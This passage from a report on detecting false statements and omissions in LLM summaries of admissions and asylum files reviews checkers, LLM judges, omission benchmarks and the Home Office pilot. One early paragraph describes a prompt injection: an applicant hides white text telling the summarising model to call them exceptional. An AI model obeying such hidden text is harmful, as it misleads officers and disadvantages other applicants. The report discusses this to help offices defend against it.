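These distortions are separate from bias in scores and decisions, which researchers have tested directly. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models make hiring, loan and admissions decisions and found influences on those decisions that the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, found that four open models acting as admissions officers favoured poorer applicants with the same academic performance. But a model that favours first-generation students in its decisions could still write a summary that omits the one sentence identifying an applicant as first-generation.

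### The applicant's own hand in the text

Applicants write much of the text that goes into a summary, and some use LLMs to do it. In *Integration of Large Language Models in Personal Statements for Neurosurgical Residency Applications*, about a quarter of surveyed students reported using one for tasks such as improving sentences. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that LLM-edited essays differ greatly from both the writer's draft and what a person's edits would have produced. The AAMC warns that AI-drafted reference letters can also be inaccurate, exaggerated or generic.

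An applicant might also try to steer the summary, for instance by adding a line to the essay in tiny white type that tells the model to call the candidate exceptional. An officer reading the essay on screen would see only blank space there. The model receives the essay and the office's instructions in one input, and it may follow the hidden line as if the office had written it.

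## How can false statements in a summary be detected?

The usual way to detect false statements is to split the summary into individual claims and compare each one with the applicant's file, by hand or with software. Software catches many errors, but it also flags some accurate summaries and tends to miss true statements that are misleading in combination. Most published tests used short news articles, so they are weak evidence of how well the software would work on applications.

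### Splitting the summary into claims

An early method of this kind was FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check LLM-generated biographies. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes the steps. GPT-3.5 breaks the biography into short sentences, each with one piece of information. The software retrieves Wikipedia passages for each sentence, and a model marks the sentence true or false. The score measures how faithful the biography is to Wikipedia.

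Researchers call a claim "atomic" if it is small enough to check in this way. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires an atomic claim to be indivisible, keep the original meaning, be worth verifying and make sense without the sentences around it. "She founded it" fails the last requirement, so the software has to write "Carla Dunn founded a bicycle repair club".

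Suppose Carla's summary contains a sentence with three claims: "Carla founded a bicycle repair club, has a Saturday job in a pharmacy and wants to study chemistry."

| Claim | Closest passage in the file | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Carla founded a bicycle repair club | Activities list: "Co-founder, bicycle repair club" | No |
| Carla has a Saturday job in a pharmacy | Activities list: "Pharmacy assistant, Saturdays" | Yes |
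| Carla wants to study chemistry | Essay: "I hope to study chemistry" | Yes |

The error shows up in the first row, where "founded" stands alone next to "co-founder". A check of the whole sentence could miss it because the other two parts are right. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives a real example from biomedicine, a three-part claim with "causing" where the evidence supported "delaying". The checker accepted the whole claim and rejected the faulty part only after software had split the claim. *CLATTER* (2025) classifies each part by whether the source supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it, and passes the claim only if the source supports every part.

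Even when checked on its own, the claim that an applicant "founded" a club is hard to judge if the applicant co-founded it. A lenient checker might accept the claim because a co-founder did found the club, though not alone. An office that cares about the difference should state in its instructions that giving an applicant sole credit for shared work counts as an error.

The splitting can also go wrong. When *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several methods on a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, all but one merged his bachelor's and master's degrees into a single claim. That would matter for an applicant who has finished only one of the degrees. Ambiguous sentences are even harder to split. If a summary says that Carla "helped run a club and a tutoring scheme for two years", the two years might apply to one activity or both. According to *Towards Effective Extraction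 and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), earlier methods either ignored such ambiguity or treated it as always resolvable.

The number of claims extracted from a text also depends on the model. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article and Gemma-27b only 14. One false claim would give a faithfulness of 95% if there were 22 claims and 93% if there were 14, so an office comparing two products should use the same model to extract claims from both sets of summaries.

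### Comparing a claim with the file

Entailment models estimate whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, software uses the model to compare a claim with the source. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) traces this use to Falke and colleagues in 2019, who found that models trained on standard entailment data did poorly on summaries. SummaC, from 2022, compared the summary and the source one pair of sentences at a time and combined the scores. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applied an entailment model to 1,800 summaries of clinical trials and counted a sentence as supported if its probability of following from the trial record was above 0.5. MiniCheck, a newer checker, was trained on examples that larger LLMs had generated.

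Many of these models can't process a long file at once, so the software finds the source sentences most similar to the claim, adds the sentences around them, scores the claim against each passage, and keeps the best score. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six checkers on long documents that included judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They reworded the summaries in ways that should have preserved the meaning, but the scores changed. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, though it did worse when a rewrite expressed the same fact as a negation, such as "never missed a class" for "attended every class". The checkers were also less reliable on claims that resembled many parts of the source. "Carla is a committed student" would be such a claim, since half her file bears on it.

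Question-answering checks take a different route. QAGS and QuestEval were early versions, and Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, describe a current one:

1. An LLM writes 4 to 10 questions about the summary and answers them from the summary.
2. It answers the same questions from the source.
3. The software compares each pair of answers and counts them as consistent if their similarity is above 0.6.

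For Carla, one question might be "What was her role in the bicycle repair club?" The answer from the summary is "founder", and the answer from the file is "co-founder". One of the similarity measures that Nguyen and colleagues tested counts shared words. If the software treats the hyphen as a space, all of the summary's answer appears in the file's answer, and half of the file's answer appears in the summary's. The similarity is then 2 × (1 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, which is above the threshold, so the check would miss the error. Requiring an exact match would catch it, but would also flag harmless rewording.

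A simpler method is to use an LLM as a judge. The office gives a model the file and the summary, and instructs it to report anything in the summary that the file doesn't support. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, also asked the judge for a reason and the exact words at fault, which an officer can then check. LLM judges are worse at noticing missing facts, as the next section explains.

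### When every claim is true

Suppose the activities list shows that Carla started her pharmacy job in eleventh grade. A summary reads: "Carla took a Saturday job in a pharmacy. Her grades fell in tenth grade." The file supports both sentences, so a claim-by-claim check gives a perfect score. But an officer would probably conclude that the job hurt her grades, when in fact it began after they fell.

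*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested checkers on summaries of books and television episodes that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to put events in a misleading order. The sources averaged about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. The test measured how often a checker scored the correct summary above the misleading one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore, which checks each claim separately, scored 50%. The best result was 64%, from GPT-4o mini judging each summary as a whole. A method that also checked the order of events beat the other claim-by-claim methods by over 8%. Splitting a summary into claims discards their order, even if one of the stronger models released since then checks them.

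A summary can also be false when each of its claims is true, if the claims are about different people. Chiang and Lee found a generated biography of Dick Hanley that combined the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supported every claim, so the FActScore was 100%. When annotators checked that all the facts belonged to one person, scores for biographies by two open models fell by 8% to 16%. A summary of Carla's application could contain the same error if a teacher's letter compared her with a former student, or if someone had put another applicant's transcript in her file.

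### How accurate are the checkers?

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared entailment models and LLM judges on four sets of summaries, mostly of news and meetings. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed summaries flagged and the share of sound summaries passed, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o had the best average, 77.4%, when it judged whole summaries. It reached 73.0% when it checked lists of claims, using a different prompt.

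Splitting a summary into claims can hurt detection partly because false alarms accumulate. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, a sound summary with 20 claims has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98²⁰).

On FaithBench, the hardest of the four sets, no judge scored above 68.8%. Tamber and colleagues raised this to 84.0% by showing the judge, o3-mini, other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. An admissions office couldn't easily do this, because people would first have to mark the errors in several summaries of each applicant's file. General examples may still help. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 LLMs and MiniCheck on claims from 14 benchmarks, and adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved the results of all but one of the LLMs. MiniCheck fell well behind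 the best model on claims that required combining several facts, as checking whether an applicant's grades recovered after an illness would.

Those models are now old. The newest test is in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026). LLM judges used a five-point scale to rate how faithful short texts were to the one to nine facts they were generated from. On a fresh sample of 108 texts, Claude Opus 5 gave the same score as the human annotators 70% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 69% to 71%, and Kimi K3 71%. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched them only 48% of the time, although the researchers had tuned the prompt on it. DeepSeek also marked down texts with counterfactual content three to four times as heavily as Kimi did. In admissions, a judge with that bias might flag an accurate summary because the applicant's life was unusual.

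Results on long documents are much less consistent. Nguyen and colleagues measured how closely their question-answering check matched human rankings of factual accuracy, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Their stronger model reached 0.68 on news but only 0.03 to 0.27 on long government reports, depending on how it compared answers. The test included only 17 of those reports, and the model had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A frontier model might do much better, but results for the newest models checking long documents are hard to find.

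A few tests have used documents about people. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing the applicant's fit for a job. MiniCheck scores showed strong support for the factual sentences, although support fell from the first to the third. The names had more effect on the wording of the assessment, especially with the open models. MiniCheck's scores are not a measured error rate, and the résumés were much tidier than real ones because their facts came from standard job descriptions.

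*DistillNote* (Boll, Boll and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM judge with two clinicians on summaries of 18 hospital admission notes. The clinicians' preferences correlated with the judge's scores at 0.67, which is encouraging but rests on very few notes. Published tests on recommendation letters or school transcripts are even harder to find.

Summaries of foreign-language documents may be harder to check. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) measured the balanced accuracy of the checker MiniCheck at 79% on English answers and 66% on French ones. A large multilingual model, Qwen2.5-72B, lost only four points, so a checker trained only on English is probably a poor choice for an office with many foreign-language documents.

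### From a benchmark to an admissions office

The number of summaries a checker flags depends on both its accuracy and how many summaries are flawed, so an office can't determine its error rate directly from the checker's accuracy. With annotated examples, the judge in Tamber and colleagues' test flagged 322 of 396 flawed summaries (a detection rate of 81%) and 27 of 203 sound ones (a false-alarm rate of 13%). The table applies these rates to 1,000 summaries.

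| Flawed summaries | Caught | False alarms | Share of flagged summaries that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 130 | 11% |
| 100 | 81 | 120 | 40% |
| 500 | 407 | 67 | 86% |

In the first row, the judge flags about 15% of the summaries when only 2% are flawed. An office that reported the flagged share as its error rate would be wrong by a factor of seven. If it knew the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f* for its own files, it could correct the figure:

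$$\text{share flawed} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{d - f}$$

But the office would have to estimate *d* and *f* from human-checked summaries of its own files. FaithBench deliberately uses articles on which checkers had disagreed, and the articles in the leaderboard it draws from have a median length of about 217 words.

Using a second model helps less if both models make the same mistakes. Atasoy and colleagues compared GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of news summaries. The two models agreed on 91% and 94% of summaries, but both matched the original human label on only 83% and 85%. In the larger set, two of the researchers reviewed 63 cases in which the models agreed with each other but not with the label. They sided with the models in 55 cases and found that both models had missed an error in the other eight. The reviewers could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed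 them. These models came from different companies. The overlap in mistakes could well be greater if the same model family writes and checks a summary, because whatever led it to misread a letter may do so again.

Human labels are also an unreliable standard. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in *Averaging Bias* that people often call a summary faithful when most of its sentences are, even if one is false. They reviewed summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five models all flagged the same sentence. Across four benchmarks, 50% to 89% of the flagged sentences they checked were unfaithful. The errors included invented content, swapped names, overstatement and words attributed to the wrong person. A checker that misses the same errors as the annotators can therefore still score well.

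Seo and colleagues found that 6.7% of the labels in their collection were wrong and another 9.1% of the examples were open to dispute. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the disputed examples moved MiniCheck from second to fifth place among nine checkers. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators agreed less about factual errors for long texts (0.42 to 0.65) than for short ones (0.63 to 0.78), even though software highlighted relevant passages for them. Before an office trusts a judge's score, it should have two officers check the same summaries and see how often they agree.

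### Why extracted fields are easier to test

Extraction avoids most of these problems. Two people can separately type in the grades from a transcript, settle differences by checking the page, and compare the result with the software's output. Nobody has to split sentences or decide whether "founded" is close enough to "co-founded". The office can also report errors by field, which might show, for instance, that dates are reliable but converted grade averages are not.

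The test still has to check a summary's values against the source, not just its format. A summary that lists a B in chemistry can fit the required template even if the student earned a different grade. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites ResumeBench, a test on résumés in several languages and layouts, as evidence that extraction remains difficult even when the output fits the template perfectly.

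If an office checks 300 randomly chosen fields and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. This holds only if errors in the fields are independent. One badly scanned page can cause errors in every grade on it, so the office should take each field from a different transcript.

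## How can omissions be detected?

A check for omissions has to start with the applicant's file instead of the summary. LLM judges detect omissions poorly when the prompt only asks whether anything important is missing. They do better when software first lists the facts in the source and then looks for each one in the summary, but even the best version missed most omissions unless it also raised many false alarms.

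### Why a missing fact is hard to see

LLMs have trouble detecting omissions even when the task doesn't require judging what matters. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and reports few wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, although a simple program could have solved the task perfectly.

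When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Scores dropped by an average of 56.9% from insertions to deletions. Fu and colleagues think the cause is attention, the mechanism by which an LLM draws on other parts of its input as it generates each token. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line leaves the model nothing to attend to. Putting a visible marker at each gap raised the same three models' scores by an average of 41.9%, which supports this explanation. An admissions office can't add these markers because it would have to know where the gaps were.

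Newer models have largely solved the easier versions of this test. In *Croissant Tasks* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on the poems and 100% on the number sequences, but only 23% or 45% on code, depending on how the researchers generated the test program. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku on documents that included legal contracts, and deletions were still harder to find than insertions. The researchers also put random spaces inside words, as OCR sometimes does. On contracts, all three models were worst at finding deleted lines when a moderate share of the words were broken up. Models could therefore find it harder to detect omissions when a transcript has been scanned, even if a person could read the text easily.

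Comparing an application with its summary is harder than any of these tests because the summary rearranges and rewords the file. *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) explains why order matters. If two texts have 100 passages each in the same order, a program can find what is missing with about 100 comparisons. If the order differs, it may need up to 10,000, because it may have to compare every passage in one text with every passage in the other. The researchers trained a small model on tasks where the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the input's length and on tasks where it grows faster. When the input grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's average score fell by 13% on the first kind of task and by 40% on the second.

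If a summary mentions no honours, an officer can't tell whether the applicant had none or the model left them out. According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), the absence of an item supports a "no" only if the evidence completely covers the question. A field that lists every honour in the file would meet that condition, but a paragraph of highlights wouldn't.

### Asking a judge what is missing

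The most thorough test of omission detection comes from medicine, where AI scribes turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a note for the patient's record. An LLM judge can compare the note with the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how well such judges find omissions. They work at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and they designed one of the methods they recommend. They have released the test data and prompts.

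Checking a summary against a clinician's note can miss omissions, because the note may lack the same facts. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the conversation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones. The standard was strict, since a doctor may have good reason to leave something out of a concise note.

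The researchers therefore built their own answer key by having one model list the facts in each transcript, without seeing the note, and other models check the list. They used this key to correct each note, then made a copy with one planted error. The benchmark has 500 such pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

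Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices:

- whether the prompt asked only if the transcript supported the note, or also if anything important was missing
- whether the judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10
- whether the software asked once, or eight times and combined the answers

Each judge's score was how often it rated the flawed note below the unflawed version of the same note, with ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

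Even the score of 0.63 overstates the designs' practical value, because an office checking a real summary has no complete version to compare it with. On single notes, the design with that score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged over 40% of notes with an omission, but also about 32% of complete notes. An officer would learn very little from a flag raised by any of these three designs.

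Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. One judge's instructions said that omissions were not errors, and deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, but each of the three versions flagged 12.1% of complete notes. An automated search for better prompts also produced no gain on new notes.

The judges in these tests could not reason before answering, so a current model might do better. With a large reasoning budget, one judge's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes. Its score on added and altered content also rose, so the gap between the two remained. In another test, a Gemini judge detected about 20% of omissions on single notes, with false-alarm rates of 1% to 4%. An office could reasonably expect a newer judge to beat the original eight, but not to find most omissions.

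### Listing the facts and checking each one

An open question about what is missing gives the judge nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues replaced it with a series of narrow questions:

1. An LLM lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second stage removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity as critical, supporting or peripheral.
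3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact, and looks again for any that seem to be absent.
4. The software flags the note if a critical fact is missing.

This method flagged 72 of the 293 notes that had an omission (24.6%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 112 complete notes (2.7%). It caught 39.7% of the critical omissions. Each flag specifies the missing fact, so a reader knows what to look for.

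The second version does the listing and checking inside one call. The model has a large reasoning budget and scores the note, and the software flags any score below 10 out of 10. A note counted as flagged if at least two of three runs flagged it. By that rule, this version detected 36.9% of all omissions and 58.9% of critical ones, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. One call cost about 5 cents, compared with 45 cents per note for the longer method, but it returned only a score, so someone would still have to find out what was missing.

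Providing a list of facts accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on the smaller set rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict for each fact, the result was 0.79.

How the software combines those verdicts also matters. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, flagging notes whose coverage of the listed facts fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. Complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. An admissions office might use average coverage to compare two products, but it's a poor way to choose which summaries to recheck.

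Both methods nearly always failed when the note omitted a fact's main statement but still gave the fact in full elsewhere. Of 57 such cases, the rule about critical facts caught none and the single call caught 4. This is probably a smaller problem in admissions, since a short summary rarely states a fact twice. The longer method's coverage score was also worse than all eight ordinary judges at detecting added or altered content, so an office that relied on it would need a separate check for false statements.

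A physician reviewed ten notes on which the longer method and the best of the eight judges disagreed, and agreed with the longer method on all ten. The physician didn't know which verdict came from which source, but was one of the researchers. No independent clinician has yet confirmed that a doctor would care about the planted omissions.

### From planted errors to real notes

Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had an omission that a separate panel had verified, and 174 had no verified error. At the original settings, the longer method flagged 51.7% of the notes with verified omissions and 22.4% of the others. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes often lack several facts, so they contained more omissions to flag than the test notes, which each lacked only one. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been omissions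 that the panel missed.

After the researchers reset the threshold on the real notes, the single call detected 32.2% of omissions with 5.2% false alarms. They didn't reset the threshold for the longer method, but its flags were still informative. For 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, it also identified the fact the panel had found missing, according to an automated comparison of the wording.

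To illustrate what these rates could mean, suppose an admissions office has 10,000 summaries and 3,000 of them, an invented figure, have a serious omission. The example also assumes that the methods work as well on applications as on clinical notes, and that they detect serious omissions at the same rate as omissions overall.

| Method and source of its rates | Omissions flagged | Omissions missed | False alarms | Unflagged summaries with a serious omission |
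|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer method, planted errors | 738 | 2,262 | 189 | 25% |
| Single call, planted errors | 1,107 | 1,893 | 434 | 22% |
| Longer method, real notes | 1,551 | 1,449 | 1,568 | 21% |
| Single call, real notes | 2,553 | 447 | 3,094 | 10% |
| Single call, real notes, new threshold | 966 | 2,034 | 364 | 23% |

In the first row, the software flags 927 summaries and is right about 738 of them (80%), which is useful for those applicants. But 25% of the unflagged summaries also have a serious omission, compared with 30% of all summaries before the check, so an officer can't treat the lack of a flag as proof that a summary is complete.

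The fourth row has the fewest missed omissions, but the software flags 5,647 of the 10,000 summaries, and more than half of those flags are false alarms. The office would have to decide whether it had the resources to investigate them all. The software itself would be fairly cheap. At the measured prices, 10,000 checks would cost about $4,500 with the longer method or $460 with the single call, though long applications could cost more to check than medical consultations.

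### Changing the source instead

Another way to test for an omission is to change a fact in the source and see whether the summary still fits, as Karkehabadi and colleagues do in COVERAGE-TRACE. To check whether Carla Dunn's summary covers her parent's illness, the software would replace "sick parent" in the teacher's letter with something like "younger brother", then compare the probability a model assigns to the existing summary given each version of the file. The probability should drop after the change if the summary mentions the sick parent and hardly move if it doesn't.

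For a summary *S* with *T* tokens and a source *X*, the method takes the average log-probability of each token given the source and the tokens before it:

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t})$$

It then subtracts the value for the altered source *X′*:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

A small difference suggests an omission. The researchers averaged the result over up to three replacements, since any single one might be unusual.

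They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary included a chosen fact and the other did not. They reported AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a summary with an omission as more suspicious than one without, where guessing gives 0.5. With four open models, the method scored 0.764 to 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best existing method they tried. When they used replacements meant for other facts, results with a single replacement fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the signal depended on changing the right fact.

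However, part of the signal came from wording, since rewriting a fact without changing its meaning also altered the summary's probability. After the researchers subtracted that effect, the scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. In one example, changing "simple" to "straightforward" reversed the result. A summary that reported the illness in different words from the teacher's letter might therefore appear to omit it.

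The method also worked less well on reasons for decisions (0.719) than on quantities (0.888), although each group had fewer than 25 pairs. In admissions, the missing fact is often a reason, as it is for Carla. The researchers limited each source to 3,500 characters, much shorter than most application files. The method also needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. Someone still has to choose the fact to test, so COVERAGE-TRACE could replace the third step of fact listing but not the grading of importance.

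### Who decides which facts matter?

Ideally, fact listing would extract the ten facts in the earlier table from Carla's file. Her summary clearly omits the illness, the recovery and the Portuguese, and a strict checker would also count her co-founding of the club as missing. Whether the software flags the summary depends on which of these facts count as critical.

| Facts the office calls critical | Critical facts missing from Carla's summary | Flag? |
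|---|---|---|
| Grade average, courses and prizes | None | No |
| The same, plus reasons for a change in grades | Illness | Yes |
| The same, plus later improvement | Illness, recovery | Yes |
| Everything | Illness, recovery, Portuguese, co-founded club | Yes |

The first rule passes a summary that could cause Carla to lose her place, while the last would flag almost every summary. Fox and colleagues saw the same effect when they extended their rule from critical to supporting facts. Detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms also rose, to 35.7%.

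Letting a model set the weights would be risky. When two models graded the importance of the same medical details without a written standard, their agreement was 0.177, barely better than chance. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.662 on a different set of details. But models can agree on a grade that an expert would reject. A physician regraded ten facts whose absence had triggered the longer method's flag and at first called only one critical. After seeing more context, the physician accepted six.

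The people who set an institution's admissions criteria should therefore write the rubric before the season starts. They can't list every fact, but they can grade types of fact, such as care duties or interrupted schooling. The rubric could also handle facts that depend on each other. For instance, it could treat any explanation for a weakness as critical when the summary reports the weakness. That rule would catch the most harmful gap in Carla's summary, but only if the first step had picked out the teacher's sentence about the illness. Nobody seems to have tested such a rubric on applications.

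### Learning importance from past readers

An office could train a model on what its readers used to write down, instead of writing rules. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) did this in *OmitEHR* with the records of 5,000 hospital stays. Each record included the original notes and a clinician's summary, probably written without an LLM because it dated from before such tools were common. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to label 2.9 million sentences from the notes by whether the clinician's summary stated their content directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. They then trained a smaller model to predict which sentences a clinician would have used.

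To check a new LLM summary, the trained model ranks every sentence in the record by importance. An LLM then searches the summary for the top 100, and the software reports any that the LLM doesn't find. This costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, about a sixth as much as having an LLM judge the importance of every sentence.

Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 LLM summaries without knowing which method had produced them. The table compares OmitEHR with a version that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance.

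| Result of the review | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one doctor | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
| Candidates confirmed by both doctors | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one doctor | 5.64 | 3.32 |

This is good evidence that past decisions contain useful information about importance. It also shows how much experts can disagree, since of the OmitEHR candidates that at least one doctor accepted, only half were accepted by both. Each candidate came with an LLM-written explanation, which may have influenced the doctors, and the researchers didn't include deliberately unimportant sentences to check whether the doctors would reject them.

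The review doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because nobody read the full records to count them. The top 100 sentences included only about 52% of the sentences that GPT-5-mini had linked to the clinicians' summaries, partly because many records had more than 100 linked sentences. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' summaries may lack important information.

That last problem would be serious in admissions. A model trained on past readers' notes would learn what readers wrote down, which may differ from what they should have considered. If they rarely mentioned care duties, the model would rank the sentence about Carla's parent low and might never check for it. If they wrote more about research prizes at well-known schools than about Saturday jobs, the model could learn that preference too. Readers may also have written some notes to justify decisions they had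 already made.

Readers' notes from before the Supreme Court restricted the use of demographic factors may also record facts that an office must now treat differently. A fact that matters greatly for a few applicants may appear too rarely for the model to learn its importance.

Berkeley's required lists of qualitative factors might be better training data than most readers' notes. An office could also combine the two approaches by training a model on past notes and always checking for the types of fact in the office's current rubric, even if the model ranks them low. To find out which important facts the model had learned to rank low, officers would need to read some complete files and compare their own lists of important facts with the model's top 100.

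## What error rates have deployed systems shown?

The only published error rate for LLM summaries in real application decisions seems to come from the Home Office, whose specialists rejected 9% of the summaries in its 2024 asylum pilots. The closest figure in admissions is for extracting grades. Thalamus claims that its Cortex software now reads more than 99.3% of medical students' clerkship grades correctly, a figure it published after residency programmes found errors. Neither figure is enough to calculate how many applicants a live system harms. The Home Office figure is more useful for judging summaries because people checked every summary for errors instead of waiting for complaints.

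### The asylum pilots of 2024

The Home Office tested its Asylum Case Summarisation tool in two eight-week phases in the same two decision-making units. It chose these units because they were available, so their staff and cases may not be typical.

| | May–June 2024 | September–October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with summaries | 60 | 45 |
| Officers without summaries | 15 | 15 |
| Survey responses from officers with summaries | 26 (43%) | 6 (13%) |

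Over both phases, the officers with summaries logged 334 cases and the comparison group logged 95. The Home Office left out the survey responses from the second phase because there were only six, so all its survey results come from 26 people. It also interviewed 11 users after the second phase.

Officers with summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average. The Home Office reports this as a 32% saving, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Some interviewees said they saved very little time because the summary had no references to the transcript. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot technically simple. An officer who doubted a sentence therefore had to search a transcript of perhaps 50 pages for its source, which made it hard for users to find errors themselves.

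In the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The other 58% may have wanted either more information or less, so the survey doesn't measure how often summaries left something out.

Another 23% of respondents, or six of 26, were not fully confident in the summaries. The Home Office introduces this figure with the words "of the summaries that progressed in the pilot", so it is easy to mistake for a share of summaries rather than users. It doesn't measure how many summaries were wrong, since a user may distrust an accurate summary or trust a flawed one.

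### What the 9% covers

Technical specialists checked every summary for false statements and omissions before any officer saw it. They removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or incomplete, and officers handled those cases in the usual way, without a summary. Most offices are unlikely to check summaries this thoroughly.

The Home Office doesn't divide the 9% into commission errors and omissions or give the number of summaries. If all 334 logged cases had a summary that passed, the specialists must have started with about 367 summaries and removed 33. With numbers that small, the underlying rate could be anywhere between about 6% and 12% through chance alone.

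The figure also depends on how strict the specialists were, and the published evaluation doesn't state their threshold for removing a summary. Many of the 9% may have been harmless if a single wrong date was enough for removal, but if the specialists removed only summaries with serious faults, more than 9% contained some error.

The specialists probably missed some errors too. Human annotators often call a summary faithful when one of its sentences is false, and omissions are harder to see. The table shows the true error rate that the 9% would imply if the specialists caught only some of the flawed summaries and never rejected a sound one.

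| Share of flawed summaries caught | Flawed before the check | Flawed among those the officers received |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 12% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 18% | 9.9% |

In the last row, almost one in ten of the summaries that pass the check is still flawed, so the check hardly helps the officers who rely on them. Only a second, independent check of the same summaries could show which row is closest to the truth, and the Home Office doesn't report one.

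### Why unchanged decision quality proves little

The Home Office also used Calibre, the system in which asylum staff record quality assessments, to review a sample of decisions from both groups. The assessors upheld a similar share of decisions in each group, and none of their reasons for faulting a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions.

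Officers in the test group received only summaries that specialists had approved. The quality review needed to detect harms such as a refusal that ignores a claimant's second arrest because the summary left it out, but the specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to cause such harms. The result is therefore evidence only about screened summaries, and it can't show what happens when officers receive unscreened ones too.

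The pilot was also too small to detect a moderate effect. If the officers had received every summary, and half of the flawed 9% had led to a decision that the assessors rejected, the share of decisions upheld would have dropped by 4.5 percentage points. Even if the assessors had reviewed all 429 logged cases, chance could easily have produced a difference of up to 9 points between the groups, assuming that 80% of decisions are normally upheld (an invented figure). The assessors reviewed only a sample, and the Home Office doesn't give its size.

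The Home Office acknowledges that it also had too few cases to test for bias across all characteristics. Outcomes did not differ significantly between the test and comparison groups for the most common nationality.

### From the pilots to live use

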